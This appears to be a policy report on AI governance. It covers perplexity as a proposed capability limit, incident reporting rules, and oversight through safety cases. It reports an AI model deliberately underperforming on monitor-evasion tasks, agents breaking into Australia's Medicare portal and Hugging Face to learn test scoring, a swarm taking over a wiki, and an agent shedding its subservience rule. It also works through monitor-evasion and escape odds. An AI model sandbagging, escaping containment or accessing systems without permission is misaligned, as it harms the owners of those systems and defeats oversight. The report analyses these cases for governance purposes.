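Because the tasks matched, a lack of skill can't explain the difference. A tester who saw only the lower score would have underestimated Astra's ability by more than a third. OpenAI associates the drop with the model's ethical doubts. Some of the work involved teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI says openly refusing would arguably have been right for many such tasks. The company's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results, but OpenAI didn't find the exact cause.

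The result undermines the third step of a capability test, in which testers try to draw out a model's best performance, because a developer with full access to its own model had trouble noticing that the model was performing below its best. It doesn't show that Astra hides dangerous skills from testers, since these were research jobs. Based on OpenAI's method, common tests could include a simple precaution in which testers give the same task under several descriptions and treat a gap between the scores as a warning.

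### Perplexity as a common yardstick

OpenAI proposed a measure in November that avoids some of these difficulties. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should use *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. He wants developers to commit to common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone.

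Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made this part of a broader proposal on 30 November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, quotes its two principles, that the limits should evolve and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, the reason to limit ability as well as bad behaviour is that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

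#### How perplexity works

Developers train a language model in two main stages, *pretraining* and then reinforcement learning. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text. Perplexity measures the result of pretraining only. To calculate it, testers take text that the model hasn't seen and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next.

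Say a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/64 and its cube root is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse of that, so it is 4: on average, the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. For a text of *N* tokens with probabilities *p*, the formula is

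perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × the sum of ln *p* over all tokens).

Researchers usually report the logarithm of this number and call it the *loss*. A lower loss is better. The first model's loss is 1.39 and the second's is 0.69.

OpenAI measured its models on internal source code, according to KIberblick's German explainer *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' summary, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for the model at 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68.

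That range may not be far away. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's data for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the older pace and less than five months at the newer one.

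The acceleration could be partly an illusion. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact and that OpenAI admits to having used a small amount of test text. The post expresses doubt that an artefact explains the curve.

Perplexity has practical advantages as a yardstick. Testers measure it before a model has learned to refuse requests or act as an assistant, so they don't have to coax out its best performance. Models have not visibly reached a ceiling on it, as they have on MMLU. A limit on perplexity would also still apply to stronger models as training methods improve, while a rule based on computing power, another common yardstick, lets more and more of them through. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the Claude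 models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, far fewer than outsiders had assumed. California's frontier AI law uses that same number to decide which models it covers.

#### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but described three drawbacks of basing a limit on it.

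The most serious is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. Faisal gives the figures:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

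The first three models differ by 22 points but have almost the same loss. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was more capable. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart, so a limit on loss would have detected hardly any of OpenAI's progress in that time.

Loss thus gives a minimum for what a model can do but no maximum. Although a low loss is a good reason to look closely at a model, a high loss does not justify less scrutiny.

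Kaplan's second objection is that developers could game the measure. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on his reply, changes to training can make the loss look worse without making the model weaker, so a developer could avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite as soon as it gave zero probability to a token that occurs. Auditors would spot that trick at once, but they might miss subtler ones unless they read the training code and data.

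Perplexity can also mislead when nobody is cheating. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the more accurate model does not always score better, because perplexity depends on confidence as well as correctness. For example, a model that ranks the right token first all four times, with a probability of 0.4 each time, has a perplexity of 2.5. A model that gives the right token a probability of 0.9 three times and 0.3 once, when it ranks a wrong token first, has a better (lower) perplexity of about 1.5.

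Third, Kaplan worries that if a limit kept developers from improving pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of environments in which its models practise tasks, and that it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If he is right, a limit meant to allow more time for safety work could make the next models less safe.

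Companies' figures are also hard to compare because each developer measures loss on its own text and splits that text into tokens in its own way. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 20, but one splits it into 25 tokens and the other into 20, their losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. This problem looks easier to fix than the others. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could build a shared dataset for all the leading companies without much trouble.

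#### What a limit might achieve

Pachocki himself had named comparison between companies and progress outside pretraining among the challenges for his proposal, so the two scientists disagree less about the facts than about whether to start with an imperfect limit. The best numerical estimate of the limit's effect comes from Ivanov's study of open models, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among open reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores still rose about half as fast as those of the best open models overall (52%, with a range of 35% to 75%). If the leading closed models follow the same pattern, which Ivanov is not sure they do, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the pace of progress. The slowdown could be smaller, because companies under a limit would have more reason to improve their models in other ways.

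Larsen and colleagues add that researchers would keep finding better pretraining methods while the limit stopped companies from using them. If a company then broke the limit, or if the limit was relaxed too quickly, capabilities could jump suddenly as the stored-up improvements came into use. They still support the proposal because a temporary delay gives people time to improve safeguards, and companies could add further limits once a standard exists. This seems the stronger position, provided nobody treats a model under the limit as safe. Downes is more dismissive and reads OpenAI's proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. His criticism has force as long as the companies can change the limits themselves.

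Alongside loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Before the Council meeting, OpenAI had asked for something close to the last of these, common measures of progress towards self-improvement. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise thinks that AI's share of the development work and people's ability to monitor the systems deserve at least as much attention as performance.

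Kaplan's measures are closer to the dangers that governments care about, but two of them have problems that perplexity is less prone to. An overall capability score depends on the model performing as well as it can, which Astra did not always do. A test of whether a model can evade monitoring is hard to interpret if the model recognises the test. A standard that combined perplexity with Kaplan's measures would therefore be harder to game than one that used either alone.

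Any such standard would need someone outside the companies to check the numbers. Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki's proposal does not specify who would do this. Kaplan suggests placing independent auditors inside the companies, where they could examine models that outsiders can't use. For example, only Anthropic's staff can use the system with the lowest loss on the company's published curve.

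## What would faster incident reports require?

Faster incident reports would require a common definition of an incident, a deadline with a clear starting point, and a recipient who can act on the report. Companies would also have to notice incidents sooner. After an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government data portal in June 2026, the prime minister's office didn't hear of it for about three months, and OpenAI itself apparently didn't know for more than half of that time.

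California and the European Union already had reporting rules that summer, but none of them clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

Altman asked the Security Council for quick reports and for secure channels. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains why these need separate designs. It distinguishes three activities:

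- **Information sharing** is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments about risks that might arise. It goes in all directions and depends on trust.
- **Incident reporting** is a formal notice to an authority that a particular event has happened. It goes one way, usually because a law requires it.
- **Incident response** is the work of containing the damage and repairing it, often before anyone knows how far it extends.

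Suppose an agent escapes from a test and enters a hospital's network. The developer responds by shutting the agent down and helping the hospital find out what it touched. The developer also reports the incident to the authority, and later shares with its competitors which weakness in the test environment let the agent out. The hospital needs to hear within hours, while the competitors are better served by a careful account that may take weeks, so a single deadline can't suit both.

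The Forum warns against deadlines that assume a company has already found the cause of an incident, because they lead to premature and unreliable reports. A common solution is to ask for a few known facts immediately and an explanation later. The Forum also warns that companies will share less if telling a competitor about a weakness can trigger a duty to report it to a regulator.

The Forum's members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have had a voluntary sharing agreement since March 2025. They exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and may use it only for safety and security. The Forum says the agreement led to concrete improvements in its first year, but in May 2026 it was still exploring how to share information with governments. OpenAI could therefore tell Anthropic about a close call without telling any public authority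 or Hugging Face, which is not a member.

### What counts as an incident

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, calls an event in which an AI system causes harm an *incident*, and one that could plausibly lead to harm a *hazard*. Its public monitor collects both from news reports and includes a very broad range of events. One entry, *OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Experience Temporary File Upload Outage* (2026), describes a period of about four hours when people had trouble uploading files to ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. Nobody suffered more than inconvenience. A researcher counting failures might want such an entry, but an official deciding whether to alert a minister immediately does not.

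California's definition is at the other extreme. Under its frontier AI law, SB 53, a "critical safety incident" is one of four things:

- death or injury after someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves
- death or injury because a developer has lost control of a model
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single event
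- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

Only the last item can apply before anyone gets hurt. This helps explain why California officials did not consider the Hugging Face break-in reportable.

Most of the argument about definitions is about near misses. The Forum would leave them to voluntary sharing, because too many minor reports could hide the serious ones. The number of reports could be very large. OpenAI's search of its past records covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to documents released in Australia. If one run in a million contained something suspicious, every billion runs would produce 1,000 reports. But the Forum's members are the companies that would have to write the reports, so they have an interest in a high threshold for reporting.

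A better rule might require a developer to report whenever an agent leaves the environment meant to contain it or enters someone else's system without permission, whether or not it does any damage. This would include the break-ins of 2026 and exclude the upload failure. It is also easier to apply than an estimate of how bad things could have become. The notice that Lehane proposed in September has a similar trigger, though it would go to the organisation whose system the agent had entered. Bengio's request for reports of *all* security incidents would also need a similar limit to keep the common definition he wanted from covering every failed login.

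### The deadlines in law and in voluntary schemes

California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines in days.

| Scheme | Events covered | First report due | Recipient |
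|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The four kinds of critical safety incident above | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred | New York State |
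| EU code of practice | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| G7 and OECD reporting framework | A company's general practices | No deadline for individual incidents | The public, through an OECD website |

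The EU code is the only one of these that sets different deadlines for different types of harm. It also calls for updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. A company can therefore send a short first notice before it knows the cause.

The American and European reporting deadlines all run from when the company learns of an incident, not from when it happens. This is fair, since nobody can report what they haven't noticed, but it means that a developer that searches its records every week will have to file more reports than one that never looks. Lawmakers could correct for this by requiring developers to monitor their agents, or by starting the deadline when a reasonably careful developer would have noticed the incident.

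The voluntary framework works more like a questionnaire. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), OpenAI answers "yes" when asked if it uses incident reports, including those from other organisations, to identify risks. It describes a feedback form and payments to outsiders who find security flaws. These are ways for the company to learn about problems, but a government also needs to know how quickly the company will report them. The Group of Seven (G7), a forum of large advanced economies, updated the framework in May 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), reports that G7 leaders discussed incident sharing at their June summit but left the framework out of their final texts.

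In a policy agenda dated 3 June, OpenAI (2026) supported the California and New York laws and a similar measure in Illinois, SB 315, partly because they provide for public reporting of safety incidents. It also listed incident reporting among "more ambitious ideas" that policymakers should begin to consider. About two weeks later, one of OpenAI's own agents was involved in a relevant incident.

### The Medicare breach

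OpenAI had asked an internal research agent how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). The agent had trouble finding the published figures, then got past the barriers of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved files that were not public. It lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

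Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. Its timeline, in Australian time, runs as follows:

- **19 June.** The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, then broke into the Medicare portal between about 4 and 5 a.m.
- **12 August.** By this date, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally. It had been reviewing old agent runs after the Hugging Face break-in.
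- **10 September.** OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public.
- **11 September.** Staff found the email during a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September.** Services Australia confirmed that the portal had a vulnerability.
- **About 19 September.** The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the incident, nine days after the email.

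Albanese called the breach unacceptable when he made it public, and criticised both the delay and OpenAI's use of a general mailbox, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) adds that three other government systems were potentially compromised, and that Albanese told Altman he was disappointed. OpenAI and the Australian government have found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

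#### What the rules would have required

The clock would have started on 12 August at the latest, when OpenAI's security team had the incident on record. If the breach had counted as reportable everywhere, the deadlines would have been these:

| Rule | First report due by | Did it apply? |
|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act | 15 August | No, it was not yet in force |
| EU code of practice | 17 August | Doubtful, because an internal research model caused harm outside the EU |
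| California, SB 53 | 27 August | Almost certainly not, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far from catastrophic |
| G7 and OECD framework | No date | It sets no duty to report individual incidents |

OpenAI's email on 10 September would have missed all three deadlines. But meeting them would not necessarily have helped Australia, because the reports would have gone to authorities in New York, the EU and California. Those authorities might have warned Australia, but none of the three schemes was designed to make a developer notify a foreign victim.

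Ordinary cybersecurity laws often require the organisation that was attacked to report the incident. The EU's NIS2 directive, for example, requires operators of important services to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident. Such a rule wouldn't have helped in June, because Services Australia learned of the break-in only from OpenAI. The developer may be the only party that knows about an incident like this.

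#### Where the time went

News of the breach took about 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the incident and at least 29 more to send the email. The Australian government then took nine days to pass the news to the prime minister's office.

A 72-hour rule that covered the case would have brought the report forward by about 26 days, and California's 15-day limit would have brought it forward by about 14. Even a rule requiring notice on the day of discovery would not have shortened the 54 days before the discovery. Monitoring the agent while it worked would have saved the most time by far. Ax Sharma, a security researcher whom Coker quotes, argued that if one of the best-resourced AI companies can't see its own agent probing someone else's system, other organisations should assume that they can't either without dedicated monitoring.

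The nine-day delay in Canberra would have been easier to avoid. OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability" and arrived in an inbox for tips from the public, so staff had to confirm that the flaw existed before they could treat the matter as a break-in by a foreign company's agent. A named contact on duty at all hours, and a standard form whose first question is whether an intrusion has taken place, would have removed most of that delay. Australia could set up both without waiting for an international agreement.

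First reports can also be wrong. The email said OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent accessed credentials such as passwords. By October, according to EconoTimes, OpenAI was saying that the agent had obtained credentials. If that is right, anyone who relied on the first notice would have underestimated the breach, and the EU's requirement for regular updates seems justified despite the paperwork.

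In the released messages, Australian officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Early publicity could have led other attackers to the same weakness, but long secrecy would have kept people who ran similar software from checking their own systems. A workable rule would require an immediate confidential warning to the victim and other exposed operators, and a public account after the repairs. A June executive order in the United States is a step toward this. Tanner and colleagues report that it directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity, through which the government and companies can voluntarily coordinate finding and fixing vulnerabilities.

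### When the victim knows first

Hugging Face disclosed its breach before OpenAI said that its own agents were responsible, according to Paubox, an email security company. Hugging Face reported that an intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but it found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models on its platform.

The agents were taking a test of whether they could turn known software weaknesses into working attacks. OpenAI said they had concentrated on solving the test and had not set out to cause wider harm. METR, the non-profit evaluator, then investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than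 to steal the answers.

METR's finding matters to other developers. A company that believed the agents were after the answers might lock away the answer key and consider the problem solved. But agents trying to find out how they will be graded could still try to break out. This kind of detail rarely fits into a 72-hour notice, and a company investigating itself may settle on a more comfortable explanation, so a good reporting system would pay for independent follow-up in serious cases.

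The episode also shows why victims and developers should report to the same authority. Hugging Face could see an intrusion but not necessarily whose agents were behind it. OpenAI had records of its agents' behaviour but would have had to recognise that they had caused another company's security incident. An authority that received a report from each company could match the two by time and target, but if the reports went to separate authorities, they might never be connected.

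### What the companies disclosed on their own

OpenAI's disclosures became more regular after an incident in the spring that it had not disclosed, in which a swarm of its agents took over a German wiki. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters wrote about it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured the employees, but the accusation was about executives more broadly.

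On 5 September, OpenAI promised a framework for reporting cyberattacks by escaped agents (MLex, *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks*, 2026). On 16 September it published six cases, the first under the new framework. In one, an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient", according to Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026). OpenAI also introduced an internal process for staff to report safety problems (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026).

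By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June. The last four involved financial, medical and government data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI rated two of these four "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. If incidents in the most serious category can go unnoticed for that long, the delay in the Medicare case was not an isolated one.

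Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed the four break-ins by its Claude models. In each, testers had told the model that it was working in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the test to the real internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. In a September assessment, Anthropic blamed the models' behaviour as well as the faulty connection. It judged that the models had dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done. The British government's testers reported a separate case.

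OpenAI's 19 incidents and Anthropic's four are not a fair measure of whose agents are more dangerous, because OpenAI's list includes several kinds of misbehaviour, while Anthropic's incidents are all intrusions into outside systems. The counts also depend on how thoroughly each company searches its records. If two companies had the same number of incidents, but one searched all its records and the other searched a tenth, the second would probably report about a tenth as many. A ranking based on voluntary reports could therefore make the company that searched properly look worse.

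Both companies voluntarily published a good deal, including embarrassing details that California's law probably would not have required them to report. But they decided what to look for, what to publish and when. The German case suggests that this discretion matters most when the news is bad and nobody outside the company has noticed.

### Punishment and the aviation precedent

A company that reports its own mistake gives the authorities evidence against it. After OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach, Albanese asked for advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the federal police. California later sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Governments have good reasons to investigate, but companies will learn to stay silent if reporting reliably brings legal trouble that they could usually avoid by saying nothing.

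Aviation has faced this problem for half a century. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American pilots, responded with a programme for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA began to collect the reports. NASA removes identifying details, analyses the reports and sends out warnings. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and operators must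 report accidents immediately to investigators through a separate system.

The aviation scheme keeps near misses apart from accidents, much as the Frontier Model Forum recommends. But a public body shares the scheme's lessons with the whole industry, while the Forum's agreement still covers only six companies. A neutral body that received reports could also have helped the OpenAI employees who knew about the German wiki. They could have reported it confidentially without going to a journalist, and someone outside the company could have judged whether other websites needed a warning.

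Two differences limit how much AI regulators can borrow from aviation. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, so removing a name usually protects the person who reports. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a report that hundreds of agents had attacked a model-sharing platform would identify the company even without its name. Also, a pilot who misreads an altitude has made an unintentional mistake, while a developer decides how much to spend on containing and monitoring its agents. If regulators were lenient about every unintended break-in, they would excuse poor containment as well as bad luck.

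In a more suitable bargain, regulators could reduce penalties for companies that report promptly and completely, without excusing the underlying conduct, and reserve the heaviest penalties for concealment. California's law already allows penalties of up to $1 million for failing to report, but that may cost a company of OpenAI's size less than a week of bad publicity would.

### Warning other countries

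The obvious precedent for requiring states to report incidents to each other is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments adopted through the International Atomic Energy Agency in September 1986. It followed another accident that a government had tried to keep quiet. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April that year, and the Soviet Union announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout.

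Its main duty applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or probably will, and the release may cross a border and matter to another country's safety. The state where the accident happened must notify the countries at risk "forthwith", either directly or through the agency. The notice gives the nature, time and place of the accident, and the state sends further information as the situation develops. Each state also names an authority and a contact point for sending and receiving these notices.

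A similar convention for AI would have addressed two failures in the Medicare case by requiring the United States to warn Australia and giving Australia a known contact to receive the warning. "Forthwith" is vague, but it avoids the argument about whether a company has 72 hours or 15 days to report when another country is already exposed.

AI incidents differ from nuclear accidents in who can discover them. Radiation drifts across borders, and neighbours can measure it, so a government that hides a large release should expect others to find out. An AI agent may leave traces that look like any other hacker's, or traces that nobody examines. Governments also know where their reactors are and license the people who run them. An American official in July 2026 might have known nothing about the agent in Australia's portal, because its developer had not yet discovered the incident. A convention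 between states would therefore need national laws requiring companies to report incidents to their governments first.

Nuclear accident notices also reveal less than AI incident reports. A government can tell its neighbours how much radiation has escaped and which way the wind is blowing without giving away much about how to build a reactor. A useful AI report may describe a weakness that attackers can still exploit, or disclose what a country's best model can do. The convention lets governments decide whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons, and negotiators of an AI agreement would have to decide whether reporting on military systems should also be voluntary.

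### The US-China channel

The United States and China came closest to such an arrangement in the week of the Security Council meeting. Their leaders had discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May but had not formalised it. On 20 September, Bessent told reporters about the notification proposal he had discussed with He Lifeng but did not explain how it would work, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the proposal left out American export controls on chips. That probably made it easier to accept, since an argument over chips could have blocked it.

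Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to the idea at their summit in Washington a few days later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as announcing a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese government as referring to "AI incidents". Both governments also announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. They separately agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

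The difference in names may be only a matter of taste, but it could affect the scope of reporting if one side read "super intelligence" as covering only the most advanced models. A definition of a reportable incident would settle the scope, but the published statements don't contain one.

EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reported that Bessent, in a speech on 10 November, described the channel as a way to give rapid warnings about serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that a week later the public still did not know who would staff it, which incidents would justify an alert or what the recipient should do next. The governments had also not announced a date for the November exchange. They had agreed to have a channel, but most of the details needed to use it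 were not public and perhaps not settled.

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lim and Kok that the channel requires the two countries only to recognise shared vulnerabilities, without first building strategic trust. He wants designated contacts, a way to classify incidents and emergency procedures, so that each side can establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. If a swarm like the one at Hugging Face entered a Chinese power company's network, Chinese officials would see an intrusion from American computers and might take it for a state attack. Quickly telling them that a test had escaped, and how to stop it, could keep them from retaliating.

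The recipient would have to believe the message, however. A government that had launched a real attack could use the same words, so the warning would need technical details that the recipient could check. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries have no shared criteria for when to give notice and no common understanding of how to respond. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with technical information that doesn't reveal sensitive details. This modest start would let both sides practise on cases in which neither had much to hide.

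Earlier direct lines have a poor record. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which Washington said was an accident, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the question is whether the two governments will use the new channel. Lim and Kok also point out that the channel has no role for the private sector.

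That omission could matter more than the choice of telephone line. The US government can warn China only after an American developer has noticed and reported the incident. If that took as long as it did in the Medicare case, Chinese engineers would probably find the intruder in the power company's network long before the warning came.

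## Who would oversee the companies, and with what powers?

In early December 2026, no law in the United States or the European Union required a company to get official permission before training a frontier model. OpenAI proposes federal testers who could advise a company but not stop it. Amodei wants an agency that could keep a dangerous model off the market. Campaign groups want companies to need a licence before training, or to stop frontier work until governments have binding rules in place.

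US authorities have already intervened. In the summer the US government restricted new models from both companies, using export controls on one of Anthropic's. In November California sued OpenAI, calling the company a public nuisance.

### Control of a model and control of a company

Altman told the Council that people must stay at the centre of AI decisions and that accountable governments must shape the most important ones. These are separate demands. Human oversight means that people control an AI system, while government oversight means that public authorities can inspect, direct and sanction the company that builds it.

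A company can have control over its models without a government having power over the company, and the reverse is also possible. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a central system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That gives OpenAI's staff more control over their models, but a government benefits only if it can find out when a halt is needed and make the company order one. Conversely, an inspector with full legal power over a company can do little once an agent is running on someone else's servers and nobody knows how to shut it down.

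Oversight by the company and by public authorities was missing in July. OpenAI's staff did not keep the agents that attacked Hugging Face inside the test, and no public authority had to approve the test beforehand.

### What a safety case would have to show

Altman said developers should put off training a model unless they could make an "extremely strong" case for human control, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says AI Training Requires an Extremely Strong Case for Human Control* (2026). Other industries already make this kind of argument in a document called a safety case. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required operators of offshore platforms to write one and get a regulator to accept it.

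A safety case starts with a claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. For a new model, the main claim might be that people can keep it under control throughout training and testing. It could rest on four others:

- **The model can't get out of its test environment.** Skilled people and older models try to break out, and the company reports how far they got.
- **Monitors notice if it tries.** Staff plant examples of known misbehaviour and count how many the monitors catch.
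- **People can stop it in time.** The company runs timed drills.
- **The model rarely tries.** Behaviour tests support this, though less well if the model can recognise a test.

The chance that a model escapes unnoticed depends on whether the barrier and the monitors fail independently. Suppose the barrier fails in 1 of 100 escape attempts and the monitors miss 1 in 10. If the two failures are independent, 1 attempt in 1,000 succeeds unnoticed. But a model capable enough to get through the barrier may also be capable enough to evade the monitors. In the worst case, the monitors miss every successful escape, and 1 attempt in 100 succeeds unnoticed.

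The difference matters when many agents run at once. About 700 agents joined the Hugging Face attack. With that many independent attempts, the chance of at least one unnoticed escape is about 50% at the lower rate and 99.9% at the higher one. A reviewer should therefore ask how the layers perform together against the same attacker.

Altman's condition is harder to meet than a condition on release, because the model doesn't exist yet when the company makes its case. The evidence has to come from earlier models, small trial versions and forecasts of what the new model will be able to do. Forecasts can be wrong, so a serious case would also name points during training at which the company stops, tests the unfinished model and continues only if the assumptions still hold. OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases and now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and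 again before release. Those reviews are useful, but they come after at least some of the training that Altman's condition covers.

The other difficulty is that whoever writes a safety case usually wants it to succeed. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. BAE Systems had written the aircraft's safety case, with another company as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, and that careful work would have exposed the fire risk.

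A good judge would try to prove the case wrong by repeating the tests behind the claims it most depends on and asking what result would have persuaded the company not to go ahead. The judge also needs the power to refuse. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a July report card from a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' ability to override its internal Safety Advisory Group. It also finds it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. Executives at both companies may therefore have the final say, even though they are under the most commercial pressure.

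### Four designs for outside oversight

#### OpenAI's federal testers

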